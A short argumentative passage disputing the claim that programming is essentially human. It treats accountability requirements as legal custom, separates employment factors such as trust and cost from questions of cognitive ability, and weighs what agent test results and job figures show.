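The claim that programming is "essentially human" because people have to answer for software is a claim about law and custom. Many legal systems similarly require a person, such as a notary, to witness a signature, although a camera could record it and recognising a face takes no special talent. A legislature could change that requirement without learning anything new about the mind.

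Trust, preference and cost can also keep programmers employed. A client may insist on a human programmer, or find one cheaper while chips are scarce, even if an AI agent would think through the problem just as well. These reasons don't support Tang's claim that AI will never match human creativity and problem-solving.

Agents' poor judgement on open-ended tasks is evidence that present systems lack some cognitive ability that experienced people have. But Kirgis and colleagues tested particular agents and do not argue that every possible machine would fail. Job figures are even weaker evidence about the mind, because companies would still employ engineers to take responsibility for software if agents did all the thinking, and could stop hiring beginners while agents still lacked an expert's judgement.
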